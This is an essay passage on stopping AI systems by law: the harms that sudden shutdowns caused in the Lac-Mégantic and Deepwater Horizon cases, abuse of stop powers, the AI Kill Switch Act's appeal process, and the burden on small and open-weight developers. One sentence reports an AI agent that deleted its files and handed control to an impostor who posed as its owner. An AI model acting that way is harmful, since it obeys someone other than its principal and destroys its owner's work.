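A stop can be dangerous if nobody plans for what follows. In July 2013 a fire broke out in the locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. But the engine had been keeping the air brakes on, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada then changed its rules on how crews must secure a parked train. An AI system that controls a water supply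 would need similar rules on how to shut it down and leave the water supply in a safe state.

A broad halt can also do great economic damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked it, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding because the judge's ruling had covered only the first order.

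The government lifted the moratorium in October 2010, earlier than planned, but some effects lasted longer. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. According to a law-review article cited by Perez, deepwater permits fell by about 71% and the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. The jobs figure is doubtful, since a federal estimate from September 2010 put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000. The moratorium's effects are also hard to separate from those of the oil spill and the stricter rules that followed.

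The Boeing 737 MAX planes that the FAA grounded at least shared a design, while the rigs covered by the deepwater drilling moratorium had different owners, equipment and safety records. An order against every frontier model because of one company's accident would be more like the moratorium. It would be easier to justify if tests showed that the other models had the same flaw.

Narrow orders and fallbacks reduce the damage from stopping an AI system but cannot eliminate it. The people ordering the stop still have to weigh the likely damage against the danger of leaving the system on, as SB 1047 would have required developers to do.

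### Abuse of the power

A government with the power to stop AI could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The California court's ruling in Anthropic's favour shows this worry is realistic.

But that case and the June export order also show that a government can act against an AI company without a kill-switch law. A well-written law could make abuse harder by requiring evidence, reasons and a quick appeal. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could seek reconsideration within 48 hours, and the government would have to decide within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. However, the order would remain in force throughout, and the bill sets no time limit on it and no conditions for restarting the system. Perez's proposal that orders expire would be a useful addition because the government would have to justify a longer stop.

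Impostors could also abuse the power to stop an AI. In one documented case, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed control to a stranger who had merely changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a reliable way to check who sent it, but a manual switch for immediate physical danger should work without that check.

### The burden on smaller companies

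David Sacks objects to Amodei's plan because large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones, and the same objection applies to rules about stopping AI. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the EU's demands on high-risk systems excessive for companies in general. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

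Legislators can limit the burden by exempting smaller companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The EU's July changes simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) notes. Exempting small companies from paperwork is sensible, but exempting them from rules that keep AI stoppable is riskier, because their models can also be dangerous.

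Exemptions do not solve the problem for open-weight developers, who cannot switch off other people's copies however much they spend. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so downloaded copies would have kept running. A rule that covered every copy would in effect ban companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models. That would make those models easier to stop, but it would also protect the large hosted providers from some of their cheapest competitors.
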